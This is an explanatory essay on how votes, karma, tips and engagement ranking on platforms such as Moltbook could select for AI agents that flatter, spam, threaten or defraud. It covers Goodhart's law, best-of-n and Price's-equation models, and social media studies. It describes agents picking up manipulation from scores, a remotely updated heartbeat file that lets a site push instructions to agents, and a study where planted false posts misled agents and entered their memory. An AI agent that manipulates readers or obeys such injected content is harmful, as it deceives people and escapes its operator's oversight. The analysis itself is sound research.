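# How engagement and reputation rewards on shared platforms select for manipulative AI agents

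## What do shared platforms reward, and how does the reward reach an agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take actions such as posting, voting, trading or sending messages without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and decides whether to keep, change or copy it. Agents increasingly work side by side on shared platforms, which include social networks and marketplaces made for people as well as sites that exist mainly for agents. The best-known agent site is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 and went viral within days. By February, agents also had their own versions of X, LinkedIn, the freelance marketplace Upwork and the betting site Polymarket (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, 2026).

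Nearly all such platforms score agents. A score here means any number by which a platform or an operator rewards agents, including votes, followers, income and engagement (measured reactions such as clicks, comments and time spent). People have long worried that such scores bring out the worst in human users. With agents, the worry is that scores may favour programs that flatter, spam, threaten or defraud, even though no operator asked for that behaviour. Judging that claim requires knowing what the scores are and how they could change what a program does. Moltbook is a good place to start because researchers have archived and analysed so much of it.

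### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, and vote posts up or down in topic communities called submolts. Votes count toward an agent's karma, a running total shown on its profile. People can read the site, but agents take part through an API, which lets one program send commands to another.

Most of these agents run on OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot), an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own computer and connects a language model to messaging apps, files and the web. OpenClaw agents differ from one another largely in a folder of text files. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads these files into the model's context, the text that the model receives before it produces anything. SOUL.md holds the persona, which an operator might describe as a cheerful security expert who keeps answers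 short. MEMORY.md holds the agent's notes for later, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to repeat on a schedule. The agent can edit these files itself.

To join Moltbook, an operator sends the agent a link to the site's skill.md file and tells it to follow the instructions. In OpenClaw, a skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability. On 30 January, Willison (2026) walked through the Moltbook skill in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The skill contains commands for registering an account, reading the feed, posting and creating communities. The operator then claims the account by confirming an email address and publishing a verification message on X.

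The skill also has the agent add an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at a fixed interval and carries out whatever steps it contains, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. In January the interval was four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February. Willison warned that whoever controls the website, rightfully or after a break-in, can send new instructions to every agent that follows this routine.

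This arrangement gives the site's owner an unusual degree of influence over its users. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and agents' behaviour before and after each change. After a rule introduced on 8 February limited newcomers to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. Advice had much less effect. From early on, the skill file encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but upvoting did not become an explicit step in the heartbeat routine until around 1 March. The site's population was changing quickly during these before-and-after comparisons, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though a cap on actions would almost certainly reduce them.

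Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's files offered agents no token or other material reward for taking part, only encouragement to be, for example, "the friend who shows up". Karma was the site's own currency, and any money that circulated around Moltbook came from outside.

### Who owns it

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta also hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. They joined the company's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The deal did not include OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's users. Its creator, Steinberger, had gone to OpenAI the month before, so he and the site ended up with competing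 companies. Digital Today reported that within days of the acquisition, Moltbook revised its terms of service to make users fully responsible for what their agents do.

The site was still running at the beginning of October 2026. It showed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. Registration is a poor measure of activity, however. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts. Activity has also become concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, whereas the ten busiest had written 6% during the viral phase. Exame names Meta as the site's buyer but does not name anyone who runs it day to day.

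Exame also cautions against overestimating how independently agents post. An agent may return every half hour without a new command, but its operator could still have chosen the subject, tone and goal.

### Karma, followers, tips and tokens

Users earn karma from other users' votes. On Moltbook, those users are agents, whose votes depend on their instructions and models. Karma mostly brings visibility. Readers can sort feeds by "Hot" or "Top", so a post with many votes reaches more agents, which can then vote on it. A high karma total on a profile may also make an agent look trustworthy.

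Upvotes are not hard to fake. In Moltbook's first days, an agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, an essay on the site's first weekend, says this was more than the number of agents on the site and concludes that a human must have found a way around the vote counter. Even when the counter works properly, one party can run many accounts and have them vote for each other, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The attack gets easier as accounts get easier to create, and creating a Moltbook account starts with a single request to the server.

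Owner verification makes faking an account somewhat harder, but it has also failed. A prankster got the X account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to confirm a fake "Grok" on Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten guessed that asking Grok to repeat the verification sentence might have been enough.

Followers are a slower kind of reward. When another account subscribes to an agent, the agent gains an audience for its later posts and the appearance of standing. Fake accounts can follow as easily as they can vote. Inflated audiences may have appeared on Moltbook almost at once. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a community, Swarm, that had attracted subscribers but showed no real posting, and gives artificial inflation and abandonment as possible explanations.

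A tip is money, usually cryptocurrency, that a reader sends to an agent or its operator. Jiang and colleagues note that Moltbook agents can control cryptocurrency wallets, so a tip can in principle pay for an agent's running costs. Tips are harder to fake in one respect, because an operator who tips their own agent from a second wallet earns nothing and loses the transaction fee. But if the platform displays the number or total of tips, the fee may be worth paying to make the agent look popular.

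Tokens are tradable digital coins, and their reward comes from a market. Someone issues a coin named after an agent, and if traders buy it, anyone who held coins from the start can sell at a profit. This turns attention into money without any reader paying for a post. Shellraiser had such a coin, with a displayed market value of $4.35 million. Astral Codex Ten assumed the number was fake without knowing how. Market value is usually calculated as the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so a tiny sale can produce a large figure. If a coin has a billion units, selling a few of them at 0.435 cents each gives a displayed value of $4.35 million, even if the buyer and the seller are the same person.

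### Manipulation and honest persuasion

An agent can raise its score by faking it, which bypasses the audience, or by influencing the audience. That influence is manipulation if it works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting its target instead of giving good reasons or real value. Four forms of manipulation matter most on shared platforms, and the invented examples below show how they differ.

Flattery is praise given to get a reaction, whether or not it is deserved. An agent might reply "the deepest thing I have read all week" to every post by a popular account, even one that contains only a broken link. Spam exploits attention through quantity, as when an agent pastes the same invitation under 400 posts overnight. A threat applies pressure, as when an agent tells a shop owner, "Give me five stars, or I will post that your shop steals card numbers." Fraud obtains something by deceit. An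 agent might sell a trading tool that doesn't exist, backed by an invented record of excellent test results.

An agent can also pursue the same rewards through honest persuasion. For example, it might post a script that halves the time needed to sort a mailbox, include the measurements, and ask anyone who finds that it works to upvote the post. This agent is trying to earn karma for its operator as much as the flatterer is, but it gives readers a reason to vote and a way to check that reason.

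One useful test is whether the message would still work if the target knew how and why the agent produced it. Flattery and fraud usually fail this test, but threats usually pass, because a target can fully understand a threat and still give in. Threats need a second test, which is whether the agent offers nothing except to refrain from causing harm. Spam needs a third, because a single copy of an invitation may be harmless even when the 400 copies together are a problem.

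Researchers who label posts draw these distinctions differently, which affects what their numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues use the label "manipulative" for love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience, and exclusionary or anti-human rhetoric. They label scams "malicious" and treat spam as a topic rather than a level of harm, so a spam post can count as safe. Their share of "manipulative" posts therefore doesn't measure manipulation in the broader sense used here. Labelling is also difficult. When two trained annotators first rated the same 100 posts for harm, their agreement was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.75 after they discussed the hard cases and rewrote the guidelines.

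### Three routes from score to behaviour

A higher score on a website changes a language model agent only if something feeds the score back to the agent. This can happen in three ways.

The reward reaches an agent most directly through its context. During a heartbeat run, the agent may fetch its notifications, its karma and the votes on its last post, and the model processes all of this as text before it writes the next post. If a post full of praise received 50 votes and a careful correction received none, the model may write more praise. It may also save a note such as "compliments do well here" to MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads in later sessions.

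Zhang and colleagues tested much of this pathway, though with a different aim. They built a closed replica of Moltbook and planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references in posts that OpenClaw agents read in the background. OpenClaw runs the heartbeat in the same session as the operator's ordinary conversation, so the claims were still in context when a question came up later. The claims misled the agents in up to 61% of cases, and apparent agreement among many other users was the most powerful cue. Routine memory-saving carried the false material into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and it influenced answers in fresh sessions at rates of up to 76%. These rates are the highest across conditions and come from a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. The experiment shows that social signals from a platform can enter an agent and stay there, but it tested what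 agents read about the world, not whether reading about their own karma has a comparable effect.

In selection without training, the agent doesn't need to read its scores. The operator compares the scores of several variants, keeps the best performers and drops the others, without changing the model's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). A variant is one version of an agent, with its own prompt, persona file, underlying model, tools or schedule. Suppose an operator runs ten variants and two of them happen to open every reply with a compliment. If those two gain the most followers, and the operator deletes the other eight and makes four extra copies of each winner, all ten now open with a compliment, though the operator may never have noticed the habit. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people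 or programs optimise it.

This kind of copying is easy when an agent is mostly a folder of text files. It can also happen across operators. Zhang and colleagues mention EvoMap, a service through which agents share strategies and inherit them from one another.

The remaining route is training. A developer can fine-tune a model on posts and their scores, which means training it further and changing its weights. One common method pairs posts on the same subject, one that scored well and one that scored badly, and adjusts the model until it is more likely to produce text like the first. The scores can come from real users or from a simulated audience made up of language models that play customers, voters or readers and choose between messages. If the audience rewarded flattery, the tendency to flatter becomes part of the model and can appear in any agent that runs on it, including agents that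 have never visited the platform.

One route can also lead to another. An agent picks up a habit from votes on its posts, its operator copies the agent because it is popular, and a developer later trains on the archive. Someone who sees only the public posts would see more flattery in each case but could not tell which route produced it. The remedy depends on the route, because an operator can delete a line from a memory file or restore an older persona in a minute, while changing a tendency in the weights usually requires more training or a different model.

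## Why does selecting for a score favour manipulation nobody asked for?

The example of the ten variants showed that copying the top scorers can spread a habit no operator asked for. Economists described a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, and simple mathematics shows how large the effect can be.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it to guide policy. Later writers extended the idea to measures in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the wording that most people now quote to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Campbell's law, a similar rule that may be older, holds that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will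 try to corrupt the indicator.

These slogans don't explain why a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest measure also tends to choose a large error. Suppose a platform's owner uses karma to find the most useful agents. Karma depends partly on usefulness and partly on luck, such as whether a post went up just before many agents checked the feed. The agent with the most karma is probably both more useful and luckier than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone and suggests it is the easiest of the four to correct, since anyone who knows the typical size of the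 error can discount the score.

A measure can also track its goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, which is called extremal Goodhart. Among posts with five to fifty upvotes, more votes might well mean a more useful post, but Shellraiser's impossibly high total on Moltbook was evidence that someone had manipulated the vote count. This failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship looks sound in all the data collected before anyone pushed the measure to an extreme.

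Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a correlation and thereby breaks it. For example, agents with more to report may earn more karma and also write longer posts. If an operator notices that high-karma agents write long posts and tells another agent to do the same, that agent adds words without adding information. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how optimising a language model for an imperfect learned score affects a more reliable one, gives a similar example about answer length.

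Finally, in adversarial Goodhart, other parties exploit the measure for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a platform gave karma for reporting spam, an operator could post spam from one account and report it from another.

Regressional Goodhart can explain manipulation that nobody wanted, if the error in the score comes from something other than luck. Adversarial Goodhart can't, because it requires someone who sets out to game the score. When an operator copies an agent that scored well by luck, the luck isn't copied, so the copies' scores fall back toward the average. But if the agent got its extra karma by complimenting everyone it replied to, the copies will give compliments too.

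### A score made of quality and manipulation

We can model a variant's score as s = q + m, where q is the points it earns through quality, such as useful or accurate posts, and m is the points it earns through manipulation. The operator sees only s. Both q and m are measured relative to the average of all variants, so a variant with q = 1 and m = −2 earns one point more than average through quality and two points fewer through manipulation.

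We assume q and m together follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their variances, var q and var m, measure how much variants differ in each part. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance. The covariance, cov(q, m), is positive if better variants tend to manipulate more, negative if they tend to manipulate less, and zero if quality and manipulation are unrelated.

How much quality should the operator expect from a variant with score s? For normal variables like these, the best estimate is a fixed multiple of the score, b × s. The right b leaves an error, q − b × s, that has zero covariance with s, because otherwise the score would contain information that the estimate had not used. Solving for b gives cov(q, s) / var s. Since s = q + m, the covariance of q and s equals var q + cov(q, m), and the expected quality is

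E[q | s] = s × (var q + cov(q, m)) / var s,

where var s = var q + var m + 2 cov(q, m). Swapping q and m gives the expected manipulation, and the two add up to s. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same multiple for very high scores, using a general goal and an error that may be correlated with it.

Now suppose an operator tries 100 variants and keeps the one with the highest score. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. For illustration, let the standard deviation across variants be 1 for the points earned through quality and 2 for the points earned through manipulation.

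If quality and manipulation are independent, the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The winner scores about 5.61 points above average. One fifth of that, or 1.12 points, comes from quality, and the other 4.49 points come from manipulation. The operator still gets a better agent than a random pick would provide, which may be one reason the manipulation goes unnoticed. But an operator who could observe quality directly and select on it alone would have gained 2.51 points of quality.

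The result is worse if quality and manipulation compete. An agent that must keep its replies short has less room for information if it opens each one with a compliment, and an agent that invents test results can skip running the tests. With a correlation of −0.6 between quality and manipulation, the covariance is −1.2 and the variance of the score is 2.6. The winner of 100 variants then has an expected quality of −0.31, slightly worse than a variant picked at random.

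| Correlation of quality and manipulation | Winner's score | Quality | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.82 | 2.03 | 4.79 |
| 0 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| −0.5 | 4.34 | 0 | 4.34 |
| −0.6 | 4.04 | −0.31 | 4.35 |
| −0.8 | 3.36 | −1.12 | 4.49 |

Expected quality falls as the score rises whenever cov(q, m) is below −var q, which makes the top of the fraction negative. In terms of correlation, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of quality divided by that of manipulation, or −0.5 in this example. A correlation can't go below −1, so expected quality can fall only if variants differ more in manipulation than in quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi state more generally that, with normal variables, the goal keeps rising with the score as long as its variance exceeds that of the error.

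All the figures in the table are averages. In the independent case, the quality of individual winners would vary around 1.12 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so some operators would get a below-average agent and others an excellent one. Picking among the very best scorers doesn't help much either. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation between goal and score shrinks toward zero as the scores get higher, even while the average goal value keeps rising. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

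The normal distribution is also a favourable assumption, since it makes extreme values very rare. Suppose instead that manipulation usually earns almost nothing, but one variant in 100 happens to use a trick worth 50 points. That variant wins whatever its quality, so its expected quality is only average and the operator gains nothing from the other 99. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses errors that follow a power law, which makes huge values much more common than a normal distribution does. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the goal and the score become negatively correlated among the top scores.

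Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an even worse case, in which the error has a power-law tail, the goal does not, and large errors tend to coincide with low values of the goal. As the score rises without limit, the expected goal falls to its minimum. The shape of the distributions on a real platform therefore matters as much as the correlation, and a site where one account can display 316,416 upvotes probably doesn't have bell-shaped scores.

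### How much selection one round involves

Best-of-n selection means producing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Its effect grows slowly with n. The winner's score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. In the independent example, the winner among ten variants already has about 2.75 points of manipulation, compared with 4.49 for a hundred, so an operator can get most of the effect without a large laboratory.

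Researchers often measure the amount of selection by KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it compares what an operator gets by picking at random with what the operator gets by keeping the best of n. To calculate it, divide each outcome's probability after selection by its probability before selection, take the logarithm, and average over the outcomes after selection. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

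KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It gives 0 for a single candidate, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simpler case that helps interpret such numbers. If someone draws samples until one falls into a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. By this measure, keeping the best of 100 variants applies as much selection as accepting only variants from a group that makes up 2.7% of all possible variants.

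The formula follows from the variants' ranks. If ties never occur, a random variant's percentile rank u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n variants rank below u is uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. For the winner, the average logarithm of u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of n × uⁿ⁻¹ is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is exact for a continuous score without ties. But a language model can produce the same output twice, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is then only an upper bound, although earlier papers had often treated it as exact. The 2024 paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never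 exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the true value when repeats are unlikely, meaning that n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. The bound is therefore nearly exact for an operator who generates 100 new persona files, but not for one who generates 100 agents from just two personas, which is close to the counterexample. Mroueh derives the same bound in a different way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) and adds bounds for other measures of divergence.

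KL divergence doesn't indicate whether selection improved quality. With a continuous score, it depends only on the number of variants, so with 100 variants it is 3.62 in every row of the table above, including the rows in which quality falls. The variances and the covariance determine how much of the winner's advantage is quality and how much is manipulation.

### Repeated rounds

An operator who copies the winners, waits for new scores and then copies the winners again is doing something close to breeding. George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation that describes how such a process changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it applies outside biology too, because it needs only "parents", "offspring" and a way to match them. The equation is

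change in average z = cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz].

Here, z is a variant's value for some trait, w is its number of copies relative to the average, and Δz is the difference in that trait between the variant and its copies. The covariance describes selection, which raises the trait if variants with more of it leave more copies. The other term describes transmission, or any changes during copying.

Let z be 1 for a manipulative variant and 0 for any other, so that the average of z is the manipulative share of the population. Suppose this share starts at 10%, the operator makes an average of 1.5 copies of each manipulative variant and 1 copy of each other variant, and all copies are perfect. The average across all variants is then 1.05 copies, so w is about 1.43 for manipulative variants and 0.95 for the rest. The covariance of w and z is 0.043, so the manipulative share rises from 10% to 14.3% in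 one round.

The ratio of manipulative to other variants starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, it is about 57.7 to 9 (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7), so manipulative variants make up 86.5% of the population.

The early rounds can look harmless. The share is 20% after two rounds and 46% after five, and it grows fastest as it passes the halfway mark. Gardner rewrites the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance, which helps show why. The slope is the extra copying that goes with one more unit of the trait, and the variance measures how much the trait varies across the population. For a trait that variants either have or lack, the variance is largest when half of them have it.

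Imperfect copying can change the result. An operator may rewrite a copied persona file or move the agent to a different underlying model, and either change may remove the habit. If one in five manipulative copies lost the habit in each round, the manipulative share would level off at 40%. If a third or more lost it, the share would shrink toward zero despite the copying advantage. A copy may also pick up a manipulative habit that its parent lacked.

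Price's equation is an identity, so it holds by definition and makes no forecast. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replies that this is useful to someone learning what the game is about, but he agrees that predictions need further assumptions. The assumption in this example is that the ratio stays at 1.5. It could easily change, for instance if flattery stopped standing out once most agents used it.

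### When the argument fails

Selection can't increase manipulation if either the slope or the variance is zero, and it reduces manipulation if the slope is negative.

The slope is negative if audiences punish manipulation. Suppose that m now measures manipulation and that readers subtract it from the score, so that s = q − m. With the same standard deviations and independent parts, the best of 100 variants is still 1.12 points above average in quality, but it is now 4.49 points below average in manipulation. Selection then works in the operator's favour, and a penalty that the operator adds to the score could have a similar effect. Whether real audiences react this way is an empirical question, and they can only punish manipulation they recognise. If readers vote down crude spam but enjoy subtle flattery, selection would still favour the flattery.

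Variants may also barely differ in manipulation. If the standard deviation of manipulation is 0.1 instead of 2, the winner gains about 2.50 points in quality and only 0.02 in manipulation. Ten agents that share a model and a persona and differ only in their posting schedule might vary this little. Selection among existing variants can't produce a behaviour that none of them shows. But each edited persona, new model or accumulated memory file adds variation, so a population that starts out uniform may not stay that way.

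Scores can also be mostly luck. If the independent example also includes luck that has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to quality or manipulation, the best of 100 variants scores about 25.7 points above average. Luck accounts for 24.5 of those points, manipulation for 0.98 and quality for 0.24. The operator has mainly picked a lucky agent, so its copies will lose most of the advantage.

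Measuring the same score more accurately strengthens selection for everything the score rewards, whether or not the operator wants it. If the operator responds by averaging 100 independent scores for each variant, the standard deviation of the luck falls from 10 to 1. The winner's quality rises from 0.24 to 1.02, but its manipulation rises from 0.98 to 4.09.

Noise also weakens selection over repeated rounds, but doesn't necessarily stop it. If luck reduced the copying advantage of manipulative variants from 1.5 to 1.05, their expected share would rise from 10% to only about 15% in ten rounds, and would take about 83 rounds to reach 86.5%. With only a handful of variants, chance could eliminate manipulation or spread it to all of them long before then.

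## What did engagement-ranked social media show?

Social networks for people provide the longest record of what online audiences reward, because their feeds ranked posts by expected reactions years before AI agents began posting.

### How the ranking works

When a user opens the app, the platform collects posts it could show, such as recent ones from accounts the user follows. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm made ten such predictions per tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. Typically, the platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts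 with the highest totals first. The user's reactions become training data for later predictions.

Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point for each like and 30 for each comment, whether the comment is grateful or furious. A recipe that 20% of readers would like and 1% would comment on gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points per reader. If 5% would like a post mocking the people who cook it and 4% would comment, that post gets 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 points per reader and appears first.

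Creators may not know the weights, but they can see which of their posts did well. They can write more posts like those, copy what works for others, or give up if nobody sees their work.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The weights in this example come from Facebook. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, and said the aim was to improve users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal papers, which they reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

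Facebook's measure of "meaningful social interactions" gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment or message 30 points. The company based this scale partly on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, according to a report on the television station KEYT's website. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting.

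The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In August 2018 tests, it slowed the decline in comments and generally increased the number of daily users, although people spent less time on the site. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

Publishers and political parties adapted too. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish political party estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such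 attacks, but "you use what works".

These sources had reasons to blame Facebook's algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party might prefer not to take responsibility for its own tone. Facebook also pointed out that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Still, parties in several countries described similar pressures, and Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder, although nobody at the company had asked for angrier posts.

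As a remedy, the data scientists proposed that Facebook stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed less false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

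In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared feeds that differed only in their ranking, which Hagey and Horwitz's account does not do. They recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations.

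| Participants' ratings | Engagement-ranked feed relative to chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by the side opposing them | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
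| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But the participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and they wanted its political tweets less.

The gap between what people react to and what they say they want is more relevant to manipulation than the finding about anger, because an angry tweet isn't necessarily manipulative. It can be accurate and give good reasons. A score built from reactions can reward qualities that the audience would rather see less of, so it could also reward manipulation.

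The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only the top of each feed over about two weeks. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, deciding which posts to like and which authors to follow, but wrote no posts. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic and polarising content than the chronological feed.

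Ranking can also concentrate attention. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' feeds and found that the algorithm gave more of the visibility to a smaller group of accounts. Much of the difference came from the account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

### How likes teach outrage

An audit of feeds shows which posts a platform promotes, but not whether the people who write them learn from the reward. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as emotions such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

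If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual on one day, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage on that user's next day of tweeting. The estimate controlled for followers, tweeting frequency, recent outrage and the feedback on other tweets. In two experiments with a total of 240 participants, positive feedback in a simulated Twitter environment also increased later outrage, which makes a causal explanation more plausible.

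The effect is small, and it would not compound daily after a single increase in likes. It was also weaker among users who had a longer history of tweeting and getting feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience rewarded. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, responded less to feedback too. They may have been following the tone around them instead of their own likes.

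In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they were when they wrote their tweets, and found that observers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Readers also rated the anger of tweets' authors in the Twitter audit, so those ratings may be too high. This would bias the comparison only if readers overestimated anger more in one feed than in the other.

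Rewards influence posting in general, not only expressions of outrage. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that a reward-learning model originally developed for animals could account for people's posting in four large datasets. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how soon people posted again.

### A model of competing creators

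Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, used game theory to study what happens when creators compete under engagement ranking. In their model, each creator makes one post and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming tricks, g, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g,

cost to the creator = q + γ × g,

benefit to the reader = q − g/t + α.

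Here γ is the effort needed to produce a unit of tricks. It lies between 0 and 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The reader's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the benefit of a post on which the creator spent no effort. Readers leave if their benefit would be negative. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those that readers would accept, and its creator earns 1.

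Suppose t and α are both 1 and tricks are free. A creator who wants an engagement of 2 could supply 2 units of quality, but this would cost 2, more than the recommendation is worth. The cheapest way to reach the same engagement is with 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 units of tricks, which costs 0.5. The reader's benefit is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0, just enough to keep the reader from leaving.

Creators therefore use as many tricks as readers will tolerate and add quality mainly to make room for more tricks, so quality and tricks rise together. In the earlier model of an operator choosing among variants, a positive correlation between quality and manipulation benefited readers because the winner also had above-average quality. Here, competition among creators takes that benefit away.

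Even random recommendations would serve these readers better. Effort wouldn't affect a creator's chance of being shown, so creators would put none into quality or tricks, and readers would get a benefit of 1 from every post. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for readers than random recommendation whenever all readers have the same tolerance and α is positive. When readers differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them.

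Making tricks take more resources can also backfire. If tricks take no resources, a creator with a budget of 1 can produce one unit of quality and two units of tricks. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5, the same budget produces only a third of a unit of quality and four thirds of a unit of tricks. The creator still needs tricks to compete, so the resources for them come partly out of quality.

These results depend on readers knowing what a post is worth to them and leaving when it isn't worth reading. That may be true of clickbait, but fraud works because the target doesn't recognise it. If readers can't detect a trick, creators don't need to add quality to compensate for it, so the outcome could be worse than in the model.

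The empirical support is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used data from Milli and colleagues, treating an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality. The two had a positive correlation of only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are also a form of engagement, so they are a doubtful measure of quality in a study of how engagement and quality differ.

### Feeds and awards that changed little

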